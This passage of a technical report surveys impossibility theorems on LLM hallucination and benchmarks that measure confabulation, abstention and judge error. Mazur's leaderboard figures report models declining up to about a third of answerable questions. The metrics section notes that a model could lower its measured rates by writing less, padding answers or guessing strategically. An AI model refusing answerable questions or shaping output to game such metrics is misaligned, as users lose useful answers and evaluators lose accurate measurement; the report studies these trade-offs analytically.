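Xu and colleagues use a narrower notion of hallucination when they discuss practical implications. They write, "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate", and limit their claim to models that eventually answer some question from outside their training data. However many questions a model declines first, once it gives a definite answer to an unseen question, f can be chosen to make that answer wrong. This version does concern confabulation, but it only shows that the model errs in some formal world. A calculator that outputs 11 for 3 + 8 also errs in some formal world, and this has no practical importance for people who use calculators.

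It follows that a model cannot eliminate its own errors by checking its work, since the model and its self-check together form another computable function. Xu and colleagues exempt systems that consult a database or search engine, because these sources add information about the ground-truth function f beyond the training examples. The exemption is possible because people can fill a database after f is chosen, whereas the diagonal argument requires the whole system to be fixed before f is chosen.

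### Infinitely many failures with almost no probability

A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still rarely fail in use, because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. Suppose users ask question i with probability (1/2)ⁱ, so they ask question 1 half the time and question 2 a quarter of the time. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but users ask one of them with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The diagonal construction produces the same pattern, with each model failing on every input from its own position onwards.

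Suzuki and colleagues make this reply. They also prove that, for any truth function and any distribution of questions, there is a training method that brings the probability of error below any positive bound, given enough good data. Their truth function is more lenient than that of Xu and colleagues because it can accept several answers to one question.

The data must meet strict conditions. The training questions must be independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions, and every training answer must be acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues say the argument still works if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. Their algorithm, the "Rote Memorizer", is trivial. It stores each question with its answer, repeats that answer if the question comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty string.

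Predicting how much data is enough also requires a bound on input length, such as knowing that 99.5% of questions have at most ten characters. Without such a bound, enough data would still exist for any given distribution, but a developer could not calculate the amount beforehand. With it, and with an alphabet of 27 characters, their formula for an error probability below 1%, with 99% confidence, gives

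m = (27¹¹ / 0.005) × ln(27¹¹ / 0.01) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ training examples.

No algorithm can avoid exponential growth of this kind in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues stress that real language has structure, so practical models may need far less. They set out to refute the argument from infinity and succeed, since the diagonal theorem doesn't exclude reading (b), a rate below a stated bound on a stated kind of question. But memorising every short string doesn't show how to build a model that achieves such a rate.

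The proof also establishes a slightly different claim from the one in the title, because with clean data the Rote Memorizer never gives a false answer and all of its "hallucinations" are empty strings. By this report's definitions, it has no confabulations from the start, and more data only increase its coverage. The result is also consistent with the singleton-rate bound, because with so much data hardly any training example would be the only one of its kind.

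### Learning to generate from examples alone

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) ask whether a program that sees only valid examples can produce valid strings it has never seen. They model this as a game in which an adversary secretly picks a target from a list of candidate "languages", each an infinite set of strings. At every step the adversary reveals one string from the target, and it must eventually reveal them all. The generator responds with a string the adversary has not yet shown, so it cannot succeed by memorising examples. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs belong to the target.

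Suppose the target is the multiples of 6, the candidates are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first three examples are 12, 24 and 36. The target could then be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. The number 48 is valid in all six cases, while 18 would be an error if the target were the multiples of 4 or 12. A generator that emits only unseen multiples of 12 never errs, but it also never produces 18. This list of candidates is an easy case because the adversary must eventually show 18, and a less cautious generator could then widen its output.

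Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every countable list of candidates, meaning one whose members can be numbered one after another, some generator succeeds. Their algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before. After the examples 12, 24 and 36, the chain might be all whole numbers, then the even numbers, then the multiples of 12. The algorithm moves down the chain over time, and once it reaches the target, or any candidate inside the target, its outputs are valid. This was surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying the target is impossible for most lists.

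For a zero target, the weakness of the result is that it sets no limit on how long the generator may keep making errors, and neither the generator nor an observer can tell when the last error has passed. The game also has no questions, so the generator can choose its own subject matter, which an assistant can't do.

### Validity against breadth

A generator can succeed in this game with very dull output. In an example from *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), a generator whose target is English could produce "this generator is good", "this generator is very good" and so on forever. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most lists, a generator cannot be valid and also have full breadth, which means that its range eventually matches the whole unseen part of the target.

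The difficulty appears with a less convenient list of candidates, which contains the full set of multiples of 6 and, for every number N, a truncated set with the multiples of 6 up to N but only powers of 6 beyond it. After the examples 12, 24 and 36, the target may be the full set or the set truncated at 36. The number 42 is an error if the target is the truncated set, but 216, which is 6³, is valid either way.

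To cover the full set, the generator must eventually include numbers such as 42 in its range, but any finite collection of examples fits some truncated set equally well. If the generator always narrows its range to a truncated set that fits, the adversary can keep revealing slightly larger multiples, so the range never settles on the full set. If it doesn't narrow its range and the target is truncated, its range will always include invalid numbers.

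Kalavasis and colleagues work mainly with random training examples instead of ones chosen by an adversary. Their theorem covers every list on which identifying the target is impossible, provided that some procedure can decide whether the generator can output a given string. They show that any generator that works token by token meets this condition, even one that can call a code interpreter, so the theorem applies to current language models.

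But the theorem sets a very strict standard, under which a generator fails if its range contains even one invalid string, however improbable. Ordinary sampling gives every token some probability, so unless developers cut off the unlikely tokens, an assistant's range contains practically every string, true or false. Such a model has full breadth but fails on validity, however rarely it errs. The theorem excludes reading (a) for a generator that must be able to produce every valid string, but it puts no lower limit on the error rate.

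If the generator also sees negative examples, which are strings marked as invalid, it can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list. In the example above, learning that 42 is invalid would immediately rule out the full set. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training may play this role. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of correctly labelled examples, while human feedback is limited and sometimes wrong.

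### Covering half of the target

Later work seems to contradict this result. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) measure breadth by density. They put the target language's strings in a fixed order and track what share of the first N the generator ever outputs as N grows. The lower density is the lowest value that this share keeps coming close to, however large N gets, so a generator needs a high share at every large N to score well. For example, the powers of 6 have density zero among the multiples of 6. Up to one million, there are 7 powers and 166,666 multiples, and the share keeps falling toward zero as the range grows.

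The original algorithm can also end up with density zero, because it keeps moving to smaller candidates. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and guarantees a lower density of at least 1/8. In a second paper, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they raised the guarantee to 1/2 for every countable list.

A deterministic generator can guarantee covering at most half of the target, even if it knows what the target is. The adversary can always take the smallest number in the target that neither side has used. For example, it can show 6 and leave 12 to the generator, then show 18 and leave 24. The generator misses only the examples it has already seen. Cai and colleagues give a simpler proof, which other researchers have formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. Cai and colleagues also show that a generator that makes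 random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary cannot react to its outputs.

The two results are compatible because they measure breadth differently. Kalavasis and colleagues consider the set of everything the generator could output at a given moment, and require that set to match the unseen target from some point on. Density is calculated from what the generator actually outputs over an endless game.

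The algorithm of Cai and colleagues shows how the second is possible without the first. Suppose the target is the full set of multiples of 6. The algorithm guesses the full set for a long stretch and outputs the smallest unused multiples. It then tries a truncated set, and returns to the full set when an example refutes the truncated one. All these outputs are valid, since every truncated set lies inside the full set. The algorithm waits exponentially longer before each new attempt to narrow its guess, so the truncated guesses account for a vanishing share of its output. If the target is instead a truncated set, guessing the full set causes some errors, but the algorithm eventually reaches the right truncated set, which no example ever refutes.

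So the generator covers half of the target without settling on what the target is. Kleinberg and Wei show that algorithms that commit to one candidate at each step cannot avoid some alternation of this sort. On some lists, any successful algorithm must keep returning to guesses whose density is close to zero.

### Errors that never stop but become rare

In the original game, the generator succeeds only if its errors eventually stop. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the errors continue forever and limit only their rate, the long-run share of steps on which the generator errs. The rate can then be zero even if there are infinitely many errors, provided that they become ever rarer. Panigrahi et al. prove that more collections of candidates are generatable under this looser requirement. The original algorithm already handles every countable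 collection, so the additional ones are all uncountable, meaning that their members cannot be listed one after another.

The example is an infinite tree where every node has two branches. A node at depth d holds d strings, and each candidate consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the root. When the adversary shows a string from a node, every other string at that node must also be valid, so the generator can safely output one of them. The generator has to guess only once the adversary has shown every string at the node. The path then continues down one of the two branches, and the adversary can always choose the one that makes the guess wrong.

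This happens at every level, so the errors never end. But the nodes get larger, and exhausting the first m of them takes 1 + 2 + … + m steps. The adversary can exhaust at most 1,413 nodes in a million steps, which limits the error rate to 0.14%, and the limit falls to 0.014% in 100 million steps. The generator therefore never satisfies reading (a), but under reading (b) it eventually meets any positive bound on the error rate.

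For other collections the rate can't fall to zero. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every rate β above 0 and up to 1, some collection is generatable at β but not at any lower rate. For example, there is a collection on which no algorithm can do better than 5%. The collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers is the extreme case. The adversary can always reveal a number larger than any used so far, and the generator never produces a correct output.

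They also noticed that, because the denominator counts repeated outputs, a generator could keep its rate low by repeating a few correct strings many times, even if most of its distinct outputs were false. The hierarchy still holds when they forbid repetition.

These floors depend on requiring the generator to output something at every step. In the tree, the generator can tell exactly when the adversary has used up a node. If it could abstain at those moments, it would make no errors and would still respond on more than 99.8% of the first million steps. The same change works for the collections Panigrahi and colleagues use to build their hierarchy of rates, where an error rate of β would become an abstention rate of β. As with the undecidable problems in logic, the theorem then limits coverage instead of accuracy.

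Each turn in the tree resembles an arbitrary fact that no earlier example reveals, such as the birthday of someone the training text never mentions. In this respect the tree may be a better model of factual knowledge than a list of number patterns, even though uncountable collections may seem remote from practice because any list of candidates we could write down is countable.

### A perfect source and an internal auction

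Two further papers come closer to the design of real systems, but each needs an assumption that limits what it shows. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (AAAI 2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) first extend the diagonal argument to models that choose outputs at random. They then prove that, for some truth functions, every ordinary model errs on some input, while a model with access to an oracle makes no errors. They call this an "absolute escape" and present it as a formal account of why retrieval works.

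Their oracle is a source whose answers are true by definition, and the model copies them. The theorem therefore shows only that a model makes no errors when it perfectly copies a perfect source. Real retrieval falls short of this. Shi and colleagues tested a retrieval system built on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 1,000 questions about invented scientific facts. It was about 98.6% accurate, with roughly 14 wrong answers. With noise in 15% of the data, it scored 76.5% on their measure of robustness.

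The oracle assumption is more reasonable under reading (c), which requires that no unsupported claim reach the user unmarked within a restricted task. The supplied documents are treated as correct by definition, so a system that only quotes them verbatim could meet the standard. The remaining risks are choosing the wrong passage and making unsupported claims in any text added to the quotation.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats a model's components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and competing to shape the answer. An ideal answer would report the components' knowledge truthfully, claim no more confidence than they supply, draw on every relevant component, and be the best answer their knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the components can meet all four conditions when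 the components contest a fact they hold in common. In a version where the components report probabilities, the conditions conflict when the components disagree about the token that actually comes next.

The theorems are conditional, and Karpowicz states that they don't show that every model or every query must fail. They also concern excess confidence, which he distinguishes from factual error. Dividing the model into components differently changes the amount of excess confidence without changing the output, so this amount can't be a measure of false statements. The auction is also an idealisation, because developers train all the parts of a transformer together towards one objective, and nobody has shown that attention heads behave like bidders with private interests.

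Karpowicz's own example further weakens the claim in his title. A model has information that two countries held trade talks, but not about how the talks ended. It could reply that the countries were negotiating and that it doesn't have information about the outcome. Karpowicz counts this as a sacrifice because users may find the reply unsatisfying, but the reply contains no confabulation. He also proves that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can check whether a supplied body of evidence entails everything in an answer. Reading (c) requires this kind of check, though, as he says, a supported answer can still be false.

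### Which readings the theorems exclude

| Result | Main assumptions | Reading of zero it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton-rate bound (Kalai and colleagues) | base model with little miscalibration; arbitrary facts | (b), for bounds below roughly the singleton rate | assistants that abstain or retrieve |
| Xu and colleagues | truth may be any computable function; no outside information | (a), for one model that must be right under every truth | (a) on a fixed, computable task; (b); (c) |
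| Suzuki and colleagues | clean answers; training questions match users' questions; vast data | none for a computable truth; (b) is attainable in principle | whether realistic data are enough |
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | countable list; endless valid examples | none | when the errors stop; how much the generator covers |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | valid examples only; no way to identify the target | (a), for a generator able to produce every valid string | (a) with a narrower range or negative examples; (b); (c) |
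| Kleinberg and Wei; Cai and colleagues | countable list; breadth added up over an endless game | none | errors at any finite stage |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | uncountable collections; an output at every step | (a) on some collections; (b) below a fixed rate on others | (a) and (b) with abstention; (c) |
| Shi and colleagues | a source identical to the truth | (a), for models without that source | (c), if retrieval and copying are reliable |
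| Karpowicz | components in conflict; a chosen way of accounting for confidence | none, because excess confidence need not be false | (a), (b) and (c) |

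## Tests against a supplied document

None of the impossibility theorems rules out a very low rate of confabulation when a system works from a fixed set of documents. Several organisations now measure that rate by giving a model a document, asking for a summary or an answer, and having a judge compare the result with the document. The judge is usually another language model or a smaller classifier, and its mistakes can be far more common than the tested model's confabulations.

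### Checking each claim

An evaluator splits an answer into claims and decides whether the document entails each one, meaning that anyone who accepts the document would have to accept the claim. For example, a model's sentence "The company, founded in 2009, doubled its revenue last year" makes two claims. An annual report that gives revenue of £40 million for one year and £80 million for the next entails the revenue claim, even if the word "doubled" never appears. If the report gives no founding date, the claim about the founding date is unsupported.

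*BigLaw Bench Hallucinations*, by Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, describes an automated version of this procedure. Harvey's models list the factual claims in an answer and check each one against the source documents, and the company reports a hallucination rate per sentence. Other tests ask for a single verdict on the whole text, which takes less work but makes it easier to miss one false detail in a long summary.

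### What the rate counts

In the Apollo example, the rate per sentence differed from the rate per summary. The size of the gap depends on how the errors are spread across answers. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, each with five sentences of two claims, and 20 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported:

| Unsupported claims | Rate per claim | Rate per sentence | Rate per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 20 answers | 2% | 4% | 20% |
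| Ten in each of 2 answers | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The rate per response also grows with length. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of ten-claim answers and 40% of fifty-claim answers contain at least one unsupported claim. For only 1% of fifty-claim answers to contain one, the rate per claim would have to be about 0.02%. A model can therefore lower its rate per response by writing less, and it can lower its rate per claim by padding an answer with safe statements copied from the document.

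The rate per response is closest to reading (c) of the zero target, since one unmarked, unsupported claim is enough to violate it.

### Summaries

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, runs a well-known leaderboard for hallucination in summaries. Each model summarises the same articles, with instructions to use only the text and not to infer anything. Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, but Vectara also reports an answer rate, which would be lower for a model that reduced its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles.

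Vectara's original dataset contained 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. The leading models eventually scored too close together to tell apart, so in late 2025 Vectara introduced a new set of more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts, such as an extract from a hardware reference manual.

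Measured rates rose because the task had become harder. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which was far more capable and had just come out, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the results suggest that stronger reasoning doesn't by itself make summaries more faithful. Alternatively, HHEM may make different mistakes on different models' writing.

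### Longer answers

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test from Google DeepMind. People wrote its 1,719 requests for summaries, answers and rewritten documents. The supplied documents average 2,500 tokens and go up to 32,000. Half of the requests are private so that developers can't train on them. A response fails if even one claim that needs support lacks it.

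A response also fails if it is too vague to be useful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The reply is fully grounded but doesn't answer the question.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and averaged their verdicts. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, with 74.2% of responses passing. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.8% failure rate is not a confabulation rate, because the failures include vague responses and responses that the judges wrongly marked as ungrounded.

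### Questions the document doesn't answer

When a user asks a question that the document doesn't answer, a model may invent an answer. Lech Mazur's confabulation leaderboard tests this with 201 questions about recent articles. A person confirmed that the articles don't answer them. Any specific answer is therefore a confabulation, so the grader mostly has to recognise whether the model answered or declined. This is easier than checking a whole summary. Mazur reports that using a model to evaluate summaries led to a very high error rate and different rankings.

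To identify models that simply decline to answer, Mazur also asks 2,612 difficult questions that the articles do answer and counts how often each model fails to respond.

| Model | Invents an answer when there is none | Declines when there is an answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 2.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.3% | 14.2% |

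These results date from August 2025 or earlier. Mazur ranks models by the average of the two rates, which puts GPT-5 first, but the best choice for a user depends on how often their questions have no answer and how much harm an invented answer would do. If 100 of 1,000 questions had no answer in the document, GPT-5 would invent about 11 answers and wrongly decline 88 times at these rates. Claude Opus 4.1 would invent two or three and wrongly decline 285 times, so it would give up more than 20 useful answers for each invented one it avoided. Gemma 3 does worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so the trade-off is not the same for every model.

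The rates are probably much higher than users would see in practice. Mazur included only questions on which at least one model had confabulated, and warns against treating the percentages as typical.

### The all-or-nothing rule in legal work

A legal memo can meet every item on a marking scheme and still contain an invented contract clause. The *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, has a rule to deny such work credit. It gives AI agents 120 private tasks from Harvey across 24 areas of law. Three judge models, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, mark the work against a list of criteria. Each task's score is the share of judges that find the work meets every criterion.

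Version 1.1 adds a check of each piece of work against the task's source documents. If the work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, the task scores zero. Minor errors appear in the results but don't affect the score. In early December 2026, the results for selected models at their highest settings were:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
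|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark met the largest share of criteria of these five models, but its score was less than half that of Astra for Law. The rule probably explains much of this gap, though comparing scores with the previous version can't establish its exact effect. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a top score of 14.2%, for Claude Fable 5, but that was on version 1.0, which had different tasks and criteria and only one judge. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

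The hallucination counts limit how much the rule can have lowered each model's score. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 hallucinations per task, or about four in 120 tasks, so the rule lowered its score by at most about 3.5 percentage points. Muse Spark had about 200 hallucinations, which could have affected every task or been concentrated in some of them.

For the OpenAI models, unmet criteria explain most of the lost marks. If a task had 30 independent criteria and a model met each one 94.4% of the time, it would meet all 30 only about 18% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra at its medium setting also had only 0.03 material hallucinations per task but scored 8.1%, so a system can come close to zero material hallucinations and still produce work that is usually incomplete.

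### How judge errors change the rate

Every rate above depends on a judge that makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some confabulations and wrongly flags some sound answers. Let p be the true rate of confabulation, s the share of confabulations that the judge catches, and f the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate m is

m = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain a confabulation, and the judge flags 80% of those and 5% of the other 9,900. It flags 80 answers correctly and 495 wrongly. The measured rate is 5.75%, almost six times the true rate of 1%, and only about 14% of the 575 flags are correct.

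Published tests suggest that many real judges are less accurate than this. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, tested a compact version of Vectara's HHEM on short answers and on summaries. Jacovi and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues compared their FACTS judges with human labels. Cheng and colleagues give precision and recall for grounded answers, from which we can calculate s and f. The last column applies the formula to a true rate of 1%:

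| Judge | Test | Confabulations caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged | Measured rate if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Jacovi and colleagues | 44% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jacovi and colleagues | 55% | 11% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | Jacovi and colleagues | 68% | 17% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cheng and colleagues | 49% | 17% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5 | Cheng and colleagues | 68% | 27% | 27.8% |
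| HHEM, short answers | Zhang and colleagues | 67% | 13% | 13.9% |
| HHEM, summaries | Zhang and colleagues | 32% | 21% | 20.7% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute HHEM's poor results on summaries to its use of one score for the whole text. Most sentences in a summary are accurate, so the score stays high even if one sentence is wrong. When they combined HHEM with a method that retrieves evidence for smaller segments, the combination caught 54% of hallucinated summaries but wrongly flagged 31% of those without hallucinations.

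A judge can have high overall accuracy despite these problems. When Jacovi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one verdict per response, it labelled 85% of responses correctly but missed 94% of the ungrounded ones. Most responses in the test were grounded, so a judge that passed nearly everything was usually right. Jacovi and colleagues chose a different prompt, with which GPT-4o caught far more ungrounded responses but had slightly lower accuracy.

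A complete list of the relevant facts probably makes a judge's work much easier. *MonperrusBench*, in which Monperrus (2026) checked what models wrote about his own life, found that leading models could identify known errors with an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The two judges that Cheng and colleagues chose scored only 0.46 and 0.50 on ungrounded answers, though the tasks are very different.

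*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) proposes a judge called FaithJudge, which is given examples of errors that people have marked in other models' responses to the same article. It agreed with human judgements notably more often than existing automated methods did, but people must first label responses for every article in the test.

### Correcting the measured rate

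If s and f are known, an evaluator can work backwards to the true rate, as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests:

p = (m − f)/(s − f).

In the example, this gives (5.75% − 5%)/(80% − 5%), or 1%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the judge flags 5.5% of sound answers instead of 5%, the same measured rate implies a true rate of about 0.3%, and if it flags 4.5%, about 1.7%. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 5% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require people to check about 180,000 sound answers, whereas the test set for the current FACTS judges contained 252.

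For FACTS, the catch rate averaged over the two judges is 58% and the false-alarm rate is 22%, so a model that never confabulated would still fail on about 22% of its responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 25.8%. If all of those failures were due to lack of grounding, its corrected rate would be about 10%. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. It would fall to zero if the false-alarm rate were 26% and rise to 19% if it were 18%.

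For o3, which failed on 63.8% of responses, the formula gives an impossible rate of 116%. Either some of its responses failed for vagueness, or the judges made mistakes on its writing at a different rate. The second explanation would be a problem for rankings as well as absolute rates, because reliable rankings require judges to treat all models' writing alike.

### When a judge reports a false zero

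A measured rate near zero shows that the judge rarely flags sound answers in that test, because false alarms would raise the rate. But the judge could still miss confabulations, since a judge that passed every answer would give any model a rate of zero.

Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, an automatically collected table of results, lists a Vectara detector with 100% precision and 26.9% recall. Every answer it flagged contained a hallucination, but it missed almost three-quarters of the answers that contained one. With a detector like this, a true hallucination rate of 1% would be measured as about 0.27%. At that true rate, a test of 200 answers would have a 58% chance of producing no flags, compared with 13% for a perfect detector.

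The same problem may affect Vectara's own leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues found that HHEM wrongly flagged 21% of sound summaries, but the lowest rate on the leaderboard is 3.3%, so the commercial version of HHEM used there must raise far fewer false alarms on the leaderboard's articles. It could also catch a different share of hallucinated summaries. If it caught 32% of them and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 3.3% would mean a true rate of about 10%.

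To support a claim of a near-zero hallucination rate, an evaluator therefore needs to know what share of hallucinations the judge catches, measured on the same kinds of documents and errors. People also have to check a random sample of the answers the judge passed, since reviewing only the flagged answers can't reveal what it missed. For the legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis reports that its judges show minimal preference for their own models' work. This eases concerns about bias but doesn't show how many hallucinations all three judges miss.

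The risk is greatest when a developer uses the same detector to filter answers and to test the filtered system. In the example of 10,000 answers, a filter that caught 80% of confabulations would withhold 80 confabulations and 495 good answers. The remaining 9,425 would include 20 confabulations, or about one in 470. If the detector classified the answers the same way in the test, the measured rate would be zero.

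## Tests of remembered facts, with the option to abstain

A question with one short, known answer is much easier to mark than a summary, because the grader mainly needs to compare the response with an answer key. Closed-book tests use thousands of such questions. The model answers from memory, without documents or web search, and the grader marks each response as correct, wrong or an abstention. The results are directly relevant to reading (b) of the zero target, a bounded error rate, but the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator.

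### SimpleQA and the price of a guess

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, with 4,326 short questions selected partly because GPT-4 models got them wrong. In 2025, Google DeepMind released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions with corrected answers and a better balance of topics. OpenAI later used SimpleQA to compare o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini. The two models had similar accuracy, but GPT-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained more.

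SimpleQA's summary score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With N questions, C correct answers and E wrong ones, it equals 2C/(N + C + E). Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Its score is 80/140, or 57%. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if correct, 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score, or about 29% in this example.

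The SimpleQA paper also suggested a simpler score, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess's chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses k = 1 for the closed-book test that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025.

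### How AA-Omniscience works

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed easy ones and revised ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

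The instructions tell the model to give only the answer, or to say so if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model grades each response. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the grader counts the reply as an abstention.

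If P is the number of partially correct answers and A the number of abstentions, the three metrics are

accuracy = C/N,

hallucination rate = E/(P + E + A),

net score = 100 × (C − E)/N.

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model that abstains on everything scores 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a future version could halve the penalty. In practice, the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

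In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the company removed questions that no longer separated the models, along with 600 that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Three error rates for one model

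Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures is the share of wrong answers, about 12% of all questions. The remaining 9% are abstentions or partially correct answers. The same 12 errors per 100 questions give three very different rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
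|---|---|---|
| Error rate, per question | 12/100 | 12% |
| Selective risk, per correct or wrong answer | 12/91 | 13% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, per response that was not fully correct | 12/21 | 57% |

Because the published accuracy and net score are rounded, the hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. When Fable 5.2 fails to give the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one more often than it abstains. The rate excludes correct answers, so it does not mean that more than half of the model's answers are false.

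For someone who relies on the answers, selective risk is the most useful of the three, since it gives the chance that a definite answer is wrong. The hallucination rate describes how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. Its one advantage is that easy questions don't dilute it. If Artificial Analysis added 3,000 questions that Fable 5.2 always got right, the error rate would fall from 12% to 6%, but the hallucination rate would still be 57%.

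The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more and makes no new errors. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because its 12 errors would be divided by 20 instead of 21. Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the combined contribution of the two would fall slightly, from 10.04 points to 10.00.

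### Knowledge and restraint

Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. In *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, Martindale (2026) reported it as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. But it must have answered far fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Settings of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the third of which is 64. Carbon's net score can't be higher than that, so with a 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy can't be above about 66%.

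Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If Carbon's accuracy were 50%, it would be wrong on 2% of questions, for a net score of 48 against Fable's 67. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three points instead of one, Carbon would score 44 and Fable 43.

A model can have accuracy without restraint, or restraint without accuracy, because accuracy depends on what it can recall and restraint depends on when it answers. Restraint requires very little knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a Liquid AI model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), has a hallucination rate of 8%. Earlier models of about this size from the same family answered 4–7% of the original questions correctly. If LFM3 answered 5% correctly, it would be wrong on 7.6% of questions, and about 60% of its definite answers would be false. A user should trust such an answer far less than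 one from Fable 5.2, even though LFM3 has a much lower hallucination rate.

Small size alone does not make a model abstain, however. LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, from the same family, had a hallucination rate of 97% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in March 2026. The difference presumably comes from training. When the benchmark launched, Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were generally more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

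Two Google models from the March results suggest that restraint need not cost many correct answers:

| Out of 6,000 questions | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 3,354 | 2,406 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,315 | 1,339 | 33 |

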